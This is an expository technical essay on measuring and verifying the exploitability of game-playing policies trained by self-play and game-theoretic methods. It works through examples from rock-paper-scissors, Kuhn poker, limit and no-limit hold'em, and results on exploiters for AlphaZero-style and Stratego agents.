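# Interpreting and Verifying Neural-Network Policies Trained by Game-Theoretic Learning

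## How game-theoretic training works and what there is to check

Game-theoretic training is a family of machine-learning methods for building agents that act against other agents. The agent is usually a neural network that takes in a situation as one player sees it and outputs a probability for each available action. This mapping from situations to action probabilities is called a policy. The network learns mostly by self-play, which means playing against current or past copies of itself. Game theory defines the target of the learning and provides a measure of how far the result falls short. Programs trained this way play chess and Go better than any human and rank near the top of human players at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) lists applications outside games, including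 autonomous vehicles, network security and aerial combat.

Nobody can read a strategy from millions of network weights. A winning record also doesn't show how well a policy would do against an opponent looking for its weaknesses. For example, KataGo, a superhuman Go program, lost to an opponent that was otherwise weak.

### Games and equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so their payoffs satisfy u₁ + u₂ = 0. A player using a mixed strategy chooses actions at random with fixed probabilities. In chess or Go, where both players see the whole board, deterministic play is enough for an equilibrium. It may not be enough when information is hidden. For example, a poker player who bets only with strong cards lets the opponent know when to fold.

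Game theorists describe hidden information with information sets. An information set contains all the game situations that a player cannot tell apart given what they have seen. In poker, for example, it contains all the deals that differ only in the opponent's cards. A policy has to give each action the same probability in every situation in the set, because the player does not know which situation is the real one. Information sets can also represent simultaneous moves. *OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper behind a standard software library for research on games, recasts rock-paper-scissors as a game in turns. The first player writes a choice on paper and lays it face down, and the second player then chooses without knowing which of three situations they are in.

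A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by changing only their own. In two-player zero-sum games the minimax theorem adds something much stronger:

max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of u₁(π₁, π₂) = v*

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and v* is the value of the game. The first player's equilibrium strategy earns at least v* on average whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent has the full table of probabilities and unlimited time to study it. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on one learning algorithm for both open and hidden-information games, calls this "perfect defence". The value need not be zero. Rudolph and colleagues put it at about 0.67 for the first player in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where neither player sees the other's marks, so the second player's equilibrium strategy guarantees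 only an average loss of no more than about 0.67.

All this depends on the players having strictly opposed interests. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player gains whatever the other loses by a mistake. With three players, or with interests that partly coincide, a mistake may hurt everyone. Equilibrium strategies are also no longer interchangeable. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but if one keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash, although each is playing an equilibrium strategy. Computing an equilibrium becomes harder too. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that it takes polynomial time in two-player zero-sum games but is PPAD-hard outside them, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method and most theorists doubt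 there is one. Being "close to equilibrium" therefore guarantees much less in driving than in two-player poker.

### Measuring how beatable a policy is

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given fixed strategy. Write b₁ for player 1's best response to π₂, and b₂ for player 2's best response to π₁. What each player could gain by switching is

δ₁ = u₁(b₁, π₂) − u₁(π₁, π₂) and δ₂ = u₂(π₁, b₂) − u₂(π₁, π₂)

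and the two usual measures are

NashConv = δ₁ + δ₂

exploitability = NashConv / 2 = [u₁(b₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, b₂)] / 2

The last step works because the payoffs under the original pair of policies cancel, so one can compute exploitability without knowing the value of the game. Both measures are zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

A rock-paper-scissors policy might play rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. A win scores +1 and a loss −1.

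| Opponent | Chance the policy wins | Chance it loses | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Always paper | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Always scissors | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

The best response to this policy is to always play paper. If both players use the policy, each could gain 0.3 by switching to paper, so exploitability is 0.3 and NashConv is 0.6.

Exploitability figures from different papers can differ by that factor of two. *OpenSpiel* and Rudolph and colleagues average over the players, while *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) reports the total over both. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) defines exploitability as the sum, which makes the same policy appear twice as exploitable. Poker papers may also convert the figure into milliblinds per hand, thousandths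 of a standard forced bet, according to *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021).

A tester whose only opponents are always-rock and always-scissors would not find a losing matchup even in a million games, because the policy averages +0.1 against the first, +0.2 against the second, and something in between against any mixture of them. Adding an opponent who plays paper 60 percent of the time and rock 40 percent would show an average loss of 0.14 a round. This is a lower bound on how much the policy loses to its worst opponent. An upper bound requires an argument that covers every opponent. That argument is easy in this game because the result against any mixed opponent is a weighted average of the three rows in the table, so the average loss cannot exceed 0.3 a round.

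Much of the testing in the field produces lower bounds on exploitability. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) score programs for repeated rock-paper-scissors by their worst result against 43 hand-written bots and treat this as an approximate exploitability, though a bot outside that set could do better against them. Another method is to train an opponent. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability*, freezing one player's policy leaves the other with an ordinary single-agent learning problem, so any reinforcement-learning method can be used to look for a best response. If the trained opponent wins, its result gives a lower bound, up to sampling noise, but a failure to win shows very little because the opponent may have been poorly trained.

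Exact computation requires traversing the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for no-limit hold'em (about 10¹⁶⁰) or Go (about 10¹⁷⁰).

Timbers and colleagues also point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is maximally exploitable, and so is a program that resigns on move one. Exploitability doesn't measure how hard the winning line is to find, so they propose also considering how much training an exploiter needs. A good exploiter is not necessarily a good player. Always-paper wins 0.3 points a round against the example policy but loses a full point a round to always-scissors.

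### Cycles

A game is transitive if, whenever strategy A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, because paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but scissors beats paper. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) use a stronger definition of transitivity, in which each agent has a single rating f and the result of v against w is f(v) − f(w). They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents splits into a transitive part in this sense and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins against some agents exactly balance its losses against others.

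Self-play relies on the transitive part of the game because it assumes that an agent able to beat its latest version can also beat all the earlier ones. Where the cyclic part dominates, training can cycle forever, with each new agent beating the last but none becoming harder to beat. Cycles also make testing unreliable. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that the tester has seen only part of, as happened to the tester who had no always-paper agent.

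*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that even Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Before the outcome is settled, each player can pass at least 1,000 bits to the other by placing stones on half the board. Strategies can use these signals to recognise each other, then win or lose as any chosen pattern of results requires. These are absurd ways to play Go, and the paper's main hypothesis is that cycles are plentiful among mediocre strategies and become rarer towards the top, like the narrowing body of a spinning top. Evidence from nine games fits that shape.

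It is still a hypothesis about the overall shape of a game, and it does not settle whether some strategy beats a particular strong network. Czarnecki and colleagues think that learning algorithms may be more prone to cycles than humans are, because a training process can find odd, weak strategies that happen to satisfy its objective. *JiangJun* (2023) reports non-transitivity among successive AlphaZero-style agents from a single self-play run in Xiangqi (Chinese chess), a game with no hidden information.

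### How the training methods produce a policy

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is the standard example of self-play with search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a network that takes a board position and outputs move probabilities p and an estimate v of the final result. A tree search then simulates continuations from the position, favouring moves with a high p, a good average v and few visits so far. The program chooses its move based on the visit counts. After the game, training moves p towards the search's visit proportions and v towards the actual result, and the improved network guides the next round of searches. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in perfect-information zero-sum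 games but may oscillate when information is hidden. However, AlphaZero trained on about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats (700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each), while Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰, and no convergence proof covers the network's extrapolation to the rest.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that addresses cycles directly by keeping a growing set of policies. It plays these policies against each other, solves the resulting table of scores for an equilibrium mixture, trains a new network to beat that mixture, adds the network to the set and repeats. Starting from always-rock, it would add paper, then scissors, and then settle on playing each a third of the time. The older double-oracle algorithm does the same with exact best responses. In two-player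 zero-sum games it is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, though in the worst case, as in rock-paper-scissors, only after adding every strategy. It can safely stop when no best response improves on the mixture, because the mixture is then an equilibrium. PSRO replaces the exact best response with deep reinforcement learning, so this stopping rule is no longer sound. If the new network fails to beat the mixture, that shows only that this training run did not find a policy that does.

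Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) works on each information set separately. The regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned by taking it than by playing as they did. In the usual version, the player next chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 meets an opponent who always plays paper, it averages −0.3. Rock would have earned −1, paper 0 and scissors +1, so the regrets are −0.7, +0.3 and +1.3, and the next strategy plays paper about 19 percent of the time, scissors 81 percent and rock never. Individual strategies keep changing sharply from round to round, but their average converges. If both players' average regret is at most ε, the average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε, and average regret falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the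 number of rounds.

Brown and colleagues' Deep CFR replaces the table of regrets with a network that learns from sampled parts of the game tree, and uses another network for the average strategy. Their regret bound includes an extra term that grows with the number of information sets and with the square root of the network's error, and more iterations do not shrink it. One of their test games has over a billion information sets and the network has 98,948 parameters, so the bound is too loose to be useful unless the error is tiny. *Bounds for Approximate Regret-Matching Algorithms* (2019) shows that the damage from such errors depends on the regret-minimising algorithm. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) notes that Deep CFR's preferred sampling scheme relies on a perfect simulator, which is available for poker but not for traffic.

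Regularised policy gradients change the learning dynamics so that the current policy itself converges, without averaging. A policy-gradient method shifts action probabilities towards actions that bring higher reward. Regularisation penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use a version called Regularised Nash Dynamics for DeepNash, their Stratego program. It adds the penalty to the rewards, trains until the policies reach the altered game's only stable point, makes that point the new reference and repeats the process. In their matching-pennies example, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the initial reference is 99.9 percent heads. At the first stable point, one player chooses heads 89.6 percent of the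 time and the other 26.3 percent. Repeated rounds bring both towards the equilibrium of 50 percent.

The convergence proof assumes smooth dynamics and exact action values. DeepNash uses a deep network, estimated values and a fixed number of learning steps per round, and it needed fine-tuning and filters at playing time to suppress unlikely blunders. Perolat and colleagues claim that it converges to an approximate equilibrium, but they also say that estimating a best response in Stratego is computationally intractable. The evidence for this claim is therefore the idealised proof and match results, without a measurement of exploitability.

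The algorithms' theoretical guarantees are a poor guide to measured exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues did 7,000 training runs on five games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. PSRO and the deep-learning descendants of CFR were largely uncompetitive, Regularised Nash Dynamics mostly trailed, and generic policy-gradient methods with well-tuned regularisation did best. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, because four of the five games resemble each other and every run stopped at 10 million steps, with exploitability apparently still falling. Even so, a proof about an algorithm in the limit is clearly weak evidence about the network a finite run produces.

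### What there is to check

The network is often only part of the player. AlphaZero's network can serve as a policy by itself if it always plays the move with the highest p. The program that beats champions adds a search, which can lead to a different move in any position. Search may reject the network's top move, or it may miss a refutation because it spends too few visits on a move to which the network gives a probability near zero. The same weights with ten visits per move and with ten thousand are different players with different exploitability. A weakness in the bare network may disappear when search is added, and an account of the network's output explains only the start of the program's decision.

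Methods without search also require specifying exactly which policy is being checked. DeepNash passes its network's output through filters before playing a move. PSRO produces a mixture of networks, and the player draws one at the start of each game. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes a method that trains policies with a learned model of the game. Its evaluation defines the policy explicitly by querying the trained network at every information set of the true game and masking illegal actions, then computes best responses to the resulting table.

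Checking such a policy can mean interpreting, debugging or verifying it. Interpreting it means explaining why it takes a particular action in a given situation. Debugging it means finding and repairing faults. Verifying it means bounding what any allowed opponent can do to it, or proving that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Hennes and colleagues combine several of these tasks when they complain that PSRO's networks are hard to "interpret, trust or debug", but the tasks are best kept separate because success at one does not ensure success at the others.

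The rock-paper-scissors policy is easy to read because it consists of only three probabilities, but they don't explain why it favors rock. Suppose a tester finds that the policy loses to always-paper and patches it by moving 0.3 of the probability from rock to scissors. The policy now plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and always-paper loses to it by an average of 0.3 a round. A tester who retests only against always-paper will miss that always-rock now beats the policy by an average of 0.2 a round.

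A policy can satisfy a specification and still play badly. It is easy to prove that the original policy plays every action at least a fifth of the time, but a policy with that property can still lose 0.3 a round. A proven bound on exploitability would rule out any loss larger than the bound, even if nobody understood why the policy plays as it does. The bound would hold only for the opponents that the proof covers, so it would not apply to someone who can glimpse the other player's hand before choosing.

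## Poker and small board games, where exploitability can be computed exactly

Computing an exact best response takes one pass through the game tree, so the main obstacle is the size of the tree. In 2011, poker researchers managed the computation for one full-sized game and found that programs that nearly tied when they played each other could differ nearly threefold in exploitability. Researchers did not run a comparable large-scale test of neural-network policies until 2025, when they used five small board and dice games.

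### Computing a best response

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. Player 1 can bet one more chip or pass, and after a pass player 2 has the same choice. A player facing a bet can call or fold.

Suppose player 2's policy is under test. Fixing it turns player 2's choices into chance events with known probabilities, like the deal. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes the standard method for computing player 1's best response, then speeds it up. The standard method goes down the tree and multiplies the probability of the deal by the probabilities of player 2's actions so far. This product, called the reach probability of a situation, leaves out player 1's actions because those are chosen on the way back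 up. Where a hand ends, the method multiplies the payoff by the reach probability. Going back up, it adds the values of the branches wherever chance or player 2 acts. Wherever player 1 acts, it adds up each action's value over all the situations in the information set and keeps the action with the highest total. The number at the top is player 1's best-response payoff. Repeating the pass with the seats swapped and averaging the two payoffs gives the exploitability.

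Now suppose player 1 passes with the queen, and player 2's policy bets every king and a fraction p of its jacks. Each of the two possible deals has a probability of 1/6, so the bet comes from a king with reach probability 1/6 and from a jack with p/6. A call wins or loses two chips and a fold loses one:

call: (1/6)(−2) + (p/6)(+2) = (p − 1)/3

fold: (1/6)(−1) + (p/6)(−1) = −(1 + p)/6

Calling is better than folding when p is above 1/3. At p = 1/2, the value of calling is −1/6 and the value of folding is −1/4, a difference of 1/12 of a chip per hand dealt. Player 1 faces this decision in a quarter of all hands, so calling gains a third of a chip each time (an average loss of 2/3 instead of 1).

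Player 1 can't see the other card and has to call against both or fold against both. A computation that picked the best action separately in each situation would have Player 1 call against the jack and fold against the king, for an average of zero. No real opponent could do that, so the computation would overstate the policy's exploitability.

Bluffing too little is also a mistake. If we count the hands in which player 2 passes with a jack and player 1's queen wins a chip, player 1 loses 1/9 of a chip with queens per hand dealt when p = 1/3, only 1/12 when p = 1/2, and nothing when p = 0. Player 2 does best at p = 1/3, where player 1 gains nothing by switching between calling and folding.

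Searching for a best response among complete plans, each of which fixes an action for every information set in advance, is impractical because there are too many plans. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has 288 information sets and more than 10⁸⁶ such plans. The sequence form avoids listing them. A sequence is a player's own actions along one path, such as "pass with the queen, then call". The sequence form represents the player's policy as a list x, which gives each sequence the product of the player's own probabilities along it. The length of this list grows in proportion to the size of the game, while the number of plans grows exponentially.

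The average payoff is xᵀAy, where y is the same kind of list for the opponent and the matrix A holds the payoff for each pair of sequences multiplied by the probability of the deal. Once y is fixed, Ay gives a value for each of player 1's sequences. The entries for calling and folding with the queen are the two expressions above. Finding the best x then only requires choosing the better action at each information set, working back from the last decisions.

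### Limit hold'em

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player game with fixed bet sizes and 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. Johanson and colleagues calculated that visiting each state once would take ten years at three billion states a second. Their program instead walks a tree of public states, each defined by what an onlooker who sees no private cards would know. At each public state, it tracks reach probabilities for all 1,326 possible hands, so one query to the tested policy covers every hand the best responder might hold. They estimate that this made the computation about 110 times faster. Ranking hands by strength made the comparisons at the end of each game 7.7 times faster, and treating suits as interchangeable shrank the tree 21.5 times. With these changes, the exact computation took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

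They used it on programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Most of the developers had grouped similar hands together to make a smaller "abstract" game, approximated an equilibrium of that game, and used the result in full hold'em. Nobody knew how much the resulting strategies could lose in the worst case. For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750 milliblinds a hand, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50.

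The top-ranked program in the 2010 competition, Rockhopper, was exploitable for 300 milliblinds a hand. A version of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean lost to Rockhopper by about 3 milliblinds a hand but was exploitable for only 135. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by 9 and was exploitable for 399, yet it won a separate event that rewarded total winnings against the whole field.

The new measurements also showed that training could go wrong unnoticed. As the solving algorithm ran longer, exploitability kept falling in the abstract game, but in the real game it fell quickly and then rose slowly, a form of overfitting. In another case, a policy trained with a false 7 percent bonus on every win was slightly less exploitable in the real game than the one trained on the true payoffs (227 against 235). Johanson and colleagues call this result surprising and suggest that the distortion may have masked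 some of the errors from grouping hands, but they leave the question open. Toy games had shown that a finer grouping can make a policy more exploitable, but in limit hold'em larger abstractions consistently helped.

Four years later, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had essentially solved the game. Their program, Cepheus, is a table of probabilities and contains no neural network. It took 900 core-years to compute and 10.9 terabytes to store. The best-response computation put its exploitability at 0.986 milliblinds a hand, a limit that holds against every possible opponent. Someone who played the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years would still have about a one in twenty chance of finishing behind. The result also bounds the value of the game, which favours the dealer by between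 87.7 and 89.7 milliblinds a hand.

Bowling and colleagues computed an average strategy, which is usually the one kept, but discarded it after finding that it was more exploitable than the final strategy.

The 2017 version of the paper plays older programs against Cepheus. All figures are milliblinds lost per hand, and the match results have margins of error of about 2.5.

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
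|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than its predecessor against Cepheus, a nearly perfect player, but was far more exploitable. It was assembled from separately solved fragments, a technique that offers no worst-case guarantee. CFR-BR and Hyperborean 2011 are indistinguishable in matches, though one is almost three times as exploitable as the other. Playing against Cepheus is a poor way to find such weaknesses because it plays the same way against everyone. It gains from its opponents' mistakes but never changes its play to provoke more of them.

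### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em a player can bet any number of chips, and computing exploitability exactly is again infeasible. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) therefore introduces a simple exploiter called local best response. It tracks the probability that the tested policy holds each of the 1,326 possible hands. After each of the policy's actions, it multiplies each hand's probability by the probability that the policy would take that action with that hand, as with the king and the jack in Kuhn poker. For each bet it considers, it then calculates how often the policy would fold and how often the exploiter's hand would win if the policy didn't fold. It assumes that nobody bets again, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

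The assumption is crude, but the exploiter always plays legal poker, so its average winnings are still a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

Matches between the top three programs of the 2016 competition were all decided by less than 24 milliblinds a hand. Lisý and Bowling tested the programs that came second and third, Slumbot and Act1, along with two older versions of Hyperborean. All four were exploitable for more than 3,180 milliblinds a hand, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Act1 was the least exploitable, though Slumbot had beaten it in the competition.

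Lisý and Bowling also varied the bets the exploiter could make, to estimate how much of the loss came from the programs' simplified betting and how much from their simplified treatment of the cards. When the exploiter could use only bet sizes from the two Hyperboreans' own abstract games, it still won about 4,700 to 4,800 milliblinds a hand. Allowing it 56 betting options added a few hundred against the 2013 version and nothing against the 2014 one, so most of the loss came from grouping the cards.

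Another program distinguished every card instead of grouping them, but it was still highly exploitable because it had trained with only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all in. An exact best response limited to those actions won 90 milliblinds a hand against it, but one that could use other bet sizes won 2,403.

This program also shows how misleading a lower bound can be. Local best response, restricted to the four actions, lost 536 milliblinds a hand to a policy that a true best response beats by 90. With all 56 options, it won 619 from Hyperborean 2013 when it could bet from the start, but 5,062 when it had to check or call through the first two rounds. When it could bet early, it made large bets before it had much information about the opponent's hand. Testing only that version would have underestimated the weakness about eightfold.

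The same method works on neural networks, since it needs only action probabilities. *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020) used it on a network trained for no-limit hold'em with the four actions, and claims the first exploitability bound for its class of algorithms in any form of that game. But the exploiter in its learning curves could only fold or call. Lisý and Bowling's exploiter, under the same restriction, won about 400 to 1,050 milliblinds a hand from programs that lost over 3,000 to a less restricted version. A low figure from a fold-or-call exploiter would therefore be weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit.

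Another option is to shrink the game until exploitability can be computed exactly. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) tests its search method on a shortened version of no-limit hold'em, not played in practice, that ends after the second betting round. The method's exploitability in this game, computed exactly, fell as it allowed the opponent more ways to continue beyond the search's depth limit.

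### Neural policies in five larger games

Until recently, most exact measurements of neural policies came from tiny games such as Leduc. The largest game in the earlier work that Rudolph and colleagues list has 24,576 information sets. In a large game, a network has to play well in situations it has never seen, rather than revisiting the same few decisions as it can in a small one. For large games, researchers mostly relied on matches between programs, which had the problems that the poker results had already exposed.

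Rudolph and colleagues chose five games of intermediate size. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns raising a claim about all four dice until one challenges the other. The other four games are ordinary and "abrupt" versions of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, played on nine cells by players who cannot see each other's pieces. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, each player tries to get three in a row. In Dark Hex, one player tries to connect the top and bottom of the board and the other tries to connect the left and right. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again in the ordinary versions but loses the turn in the abrupt ones.

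| Game | Information sets | Value to first player | Seconds per best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.018 | 11 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.000 | 47 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.384 | 47 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 | 27 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 | 27 |

The times are for exp-a-spiel, the library released with the paper. OpenSpiel's best-response code ran out of memory on all five games on a machine with 256 gigabytes. Exp-a-spiel converts both policies to the sequence form, which is roughly a thousand times more compact than the game trees. It generates entries of the payoff matrix as needed instead of storing the whole matrix.

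They compared seven algorithms. Besides PSRO and Regularised Nash Dynamics, they included neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which trains a best response to the average of past play, and ESCHER, a neural version of CFR. The other three, PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent, are generic policy-gradient methods; PPO and PPG come from ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. They ran each algorithm with 50 settings per game and three random seeds per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then reran the best five settings for each algorithm in each game with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs.

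ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO reached an equilibrium in some Dark Hex runs but did badly in the other three board games. Even at the tenth percentile of its settings, PSRO's exploitability in the four board games was between 0.72 and 0.80, and the median was about 0.99 or higher. A value of 1 means the best response wins every game. In Dark Hex, which has no draws, 0.72 corresponds to an opponent who wins 86 percent of the time. A twentyfold increase in the range of training episodes for each new policy made PSRO worse, possibly because the budget of 10 million steps then allowed fewer new policies. NFSP, like Regularised Nash Dynamics, sometimes matched the three generic methods but usually trailed them. The generic methods performed about equally. Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

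This went against a common belief in the field. Researchers had built more elaborate game-theoretic algorithms to avoid the cycles of plain self-play, and they mostly used PPO as a baseline to beat. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that PPO had been run with the wrong settings. Policy-gradient methods usually include an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its action probabilities spread out. The best average results came with a bonus coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. A nearly deterministic policy may be fine in a single-agent task, but a player in a game with hidden information often has to randomise.

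The comparison has weaknesses besides the similarity of the games and the short training. It tested one algorithm from each rival family and used the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. The researchers who tuned the rivals expected them to lose, so they published every run and setting. They say they have not established their hypothesis. I am more confident in the narrower conclusion that a well-tuned generic method is a strong baseline and that earlier papers rarely included one.

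The winners were still far from equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues checked their version of magnetic mirror descent against earlier results and found an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. Discounted CFR, which stores separate numbers for every information set in a table, reached 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same games after 512 iterations. These games are small enough for the table to fit in memory, whereas a network is worth using when a table would not fit.

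Dark Hex has an even simpler solution. Rudolph and colleagues give a deterministic strategy that always wins for the first player, drawn as a short diagram of which cells to try in which order. They verified it by playing it against a policy that picks uniformly among legal moves, and it averaged exactly 1. Random play gives every legal line some probability, so a single losing line would have pulled the average below 1. This check works only for a strategy that always wins, and they suspect that none exists on a 4×4 board.

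*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows Regularised Nash Dynamics, which had performed poorly. Yu and colleagues suspected that its update rule was at fault, so they replaced the rule with standard policy-gradient updates but kept the idea of repeatedly moving the reference policy. They report exploitability comparable to or lower than that of earlier methods in Leduc, Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Their convergence proof covers an idealised version that enumerates the whole game, and they give no guarantee for the practical algorithm. For Battleship and no-limit hold'em, they compare average payoffs in matches instead of exploitability.

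### Where the fault lies and who could find it

A policy that loses a tenth of a chip on every hand has the same exploitability as one that loses a hundred chips on one hand in a thousand. Someone deciding whether to use a policy would want to know which kind of loss it has. The best response helps partly, because one can look up where it wins chips, but the policy's mistake may be elsewhere. In the Kuhn example, player 1 wins chips by calling with the queen, but the mistake is how often player 2 bets with the jack.

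Removing parts of a player one at a time can be more informative. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise search algorithms, and selected them by their results in play. They then computed exact exploitability, which they had not used for selection, in Kuhn poker, Leduc and Liar's Dice. The new search procedure alone was less exploitable than a standard one, even with a tenth to a twentieth of the simulations. Adding the model's evaluations of positions and moves lowered exploitability to 0.907 in Leduc and 0.475 in Liar's Dice.

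Another part of the program guesses the opponent's hidden cards from their actions. Switching it on raised the figures to 1.207 and 0.570. Li and colleagues explain that such guesses assume something about how the opponent plays, and a worst-case opponent can make them wrong by acting deceptively. This component had survived selection by match results. The exact figures revealed the damage, but tracing it to this component required comparing the program with and without it, which was possible because the program had separable parts. A single trained network has no such obvious parts to remove.

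Exploitability also assumes an opponent who knows the policy's probabilities in every situation. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone without that knowledge could win the full 135 milliblinds a hand from Hyperborean. An opponent at the table has to infer the probabilities from hands that mostly end before the cards are shown, and the match may end before they have seen enough hands to do so.

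A large weakness can be easy to find with access to the policy. Lisý and Bowling's exploiter looks only one action ahead and uses no learning. Its slowest tests took up to eight hours per thousand hands, mainly because it had to query the tested program for what it would do with every hand it might hold. Anyone with a copy of a trained network could query it in the same way.

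## AlphaZero and Stratego, where exploiters must be learned

When a game is too large to compute an exact best response, a tester can train a neural network to look for one. The result then depends on the exploiter as well as its target. In Go, one exploiting algorithm won about 20 percent of its games against one AlphaZero agent and 40 percent against another when it trained directly against them, but about 90 percent after it had practised on weakened versions. Recent claims of superhuman play in Stratego and in Generals.io, an online strategy game, are based mainly on matches against people, who can play far fewer games than a trained exploiter.

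### Training an exploiter

Timbers and colleagues built their exploiter, ISMCTS-BR, by combining AlphaZero's training method with the idea behind Lisý and Bowling's local best response. ISMCTS-BR searches more than one action ahead and learns to estimate a position's value instead of relying on a hand-written rule.

The target's policy stays frozen throughout. Before each move, the exploiter runs many simulations. Each starts by sampling the target's hidden information from the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives, based on how the target plays. In the Kuhn poker example, player 2 bets every king and half its jacks, so a bet comes from a king two-thirds of the time. After a bet, about that share of the simulations would give player 2 a king.

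As the simulation then plays forward, the exploiter chooses its own moves as AlphaZero's search does, but takes the target's moves from the frozen policy. AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent is also looking for the best move, while this search can steer towards positions where the target is known to make mistakes. When a simulation reaches a new position, the exploiter's network estimates the result from there. The network learns from the exploiter's games in the same way as AlphaZero's network learns from its own.

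To converge to a best response, the search must draw the hidden information from the right probabilities. An older version skipped this step and does not converge even with unlimited simulations.

The exploiter can work with an imperfect model of its target. If the target is slow to query, a tester can train an imitation to use in the simulations. If the target outputs only its moves, the tester can estimate its move probabilities by querying it repeatedly. A poor model weakens the exploiter, but the final score is still a lower bound because it comes from games against the real target.

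### How much of the weakness it finds

Timbers and colleagues first tested ISMCTS-BR on seven small versions of Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards, and Scotland Yard, a pursuit game on a map. These games were small enough to compute NashConv exactly. The targets were approximate equilibria, produced by deliberately stopping a CFR variant after ten iterations. ISMCTS-BR found between 94.9 and 99.9 percent of the exact NashConv.

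It did less well in larger games, even against very simple targets. Against a limit hold'em policy that raises at every opportunity, it won 89 percent of what an exact best response would win. Against a policy that acts at random, it won 7,960 of a possible 8,800 milliblinds a hand, summed over both seats, while local best response won 5,690.

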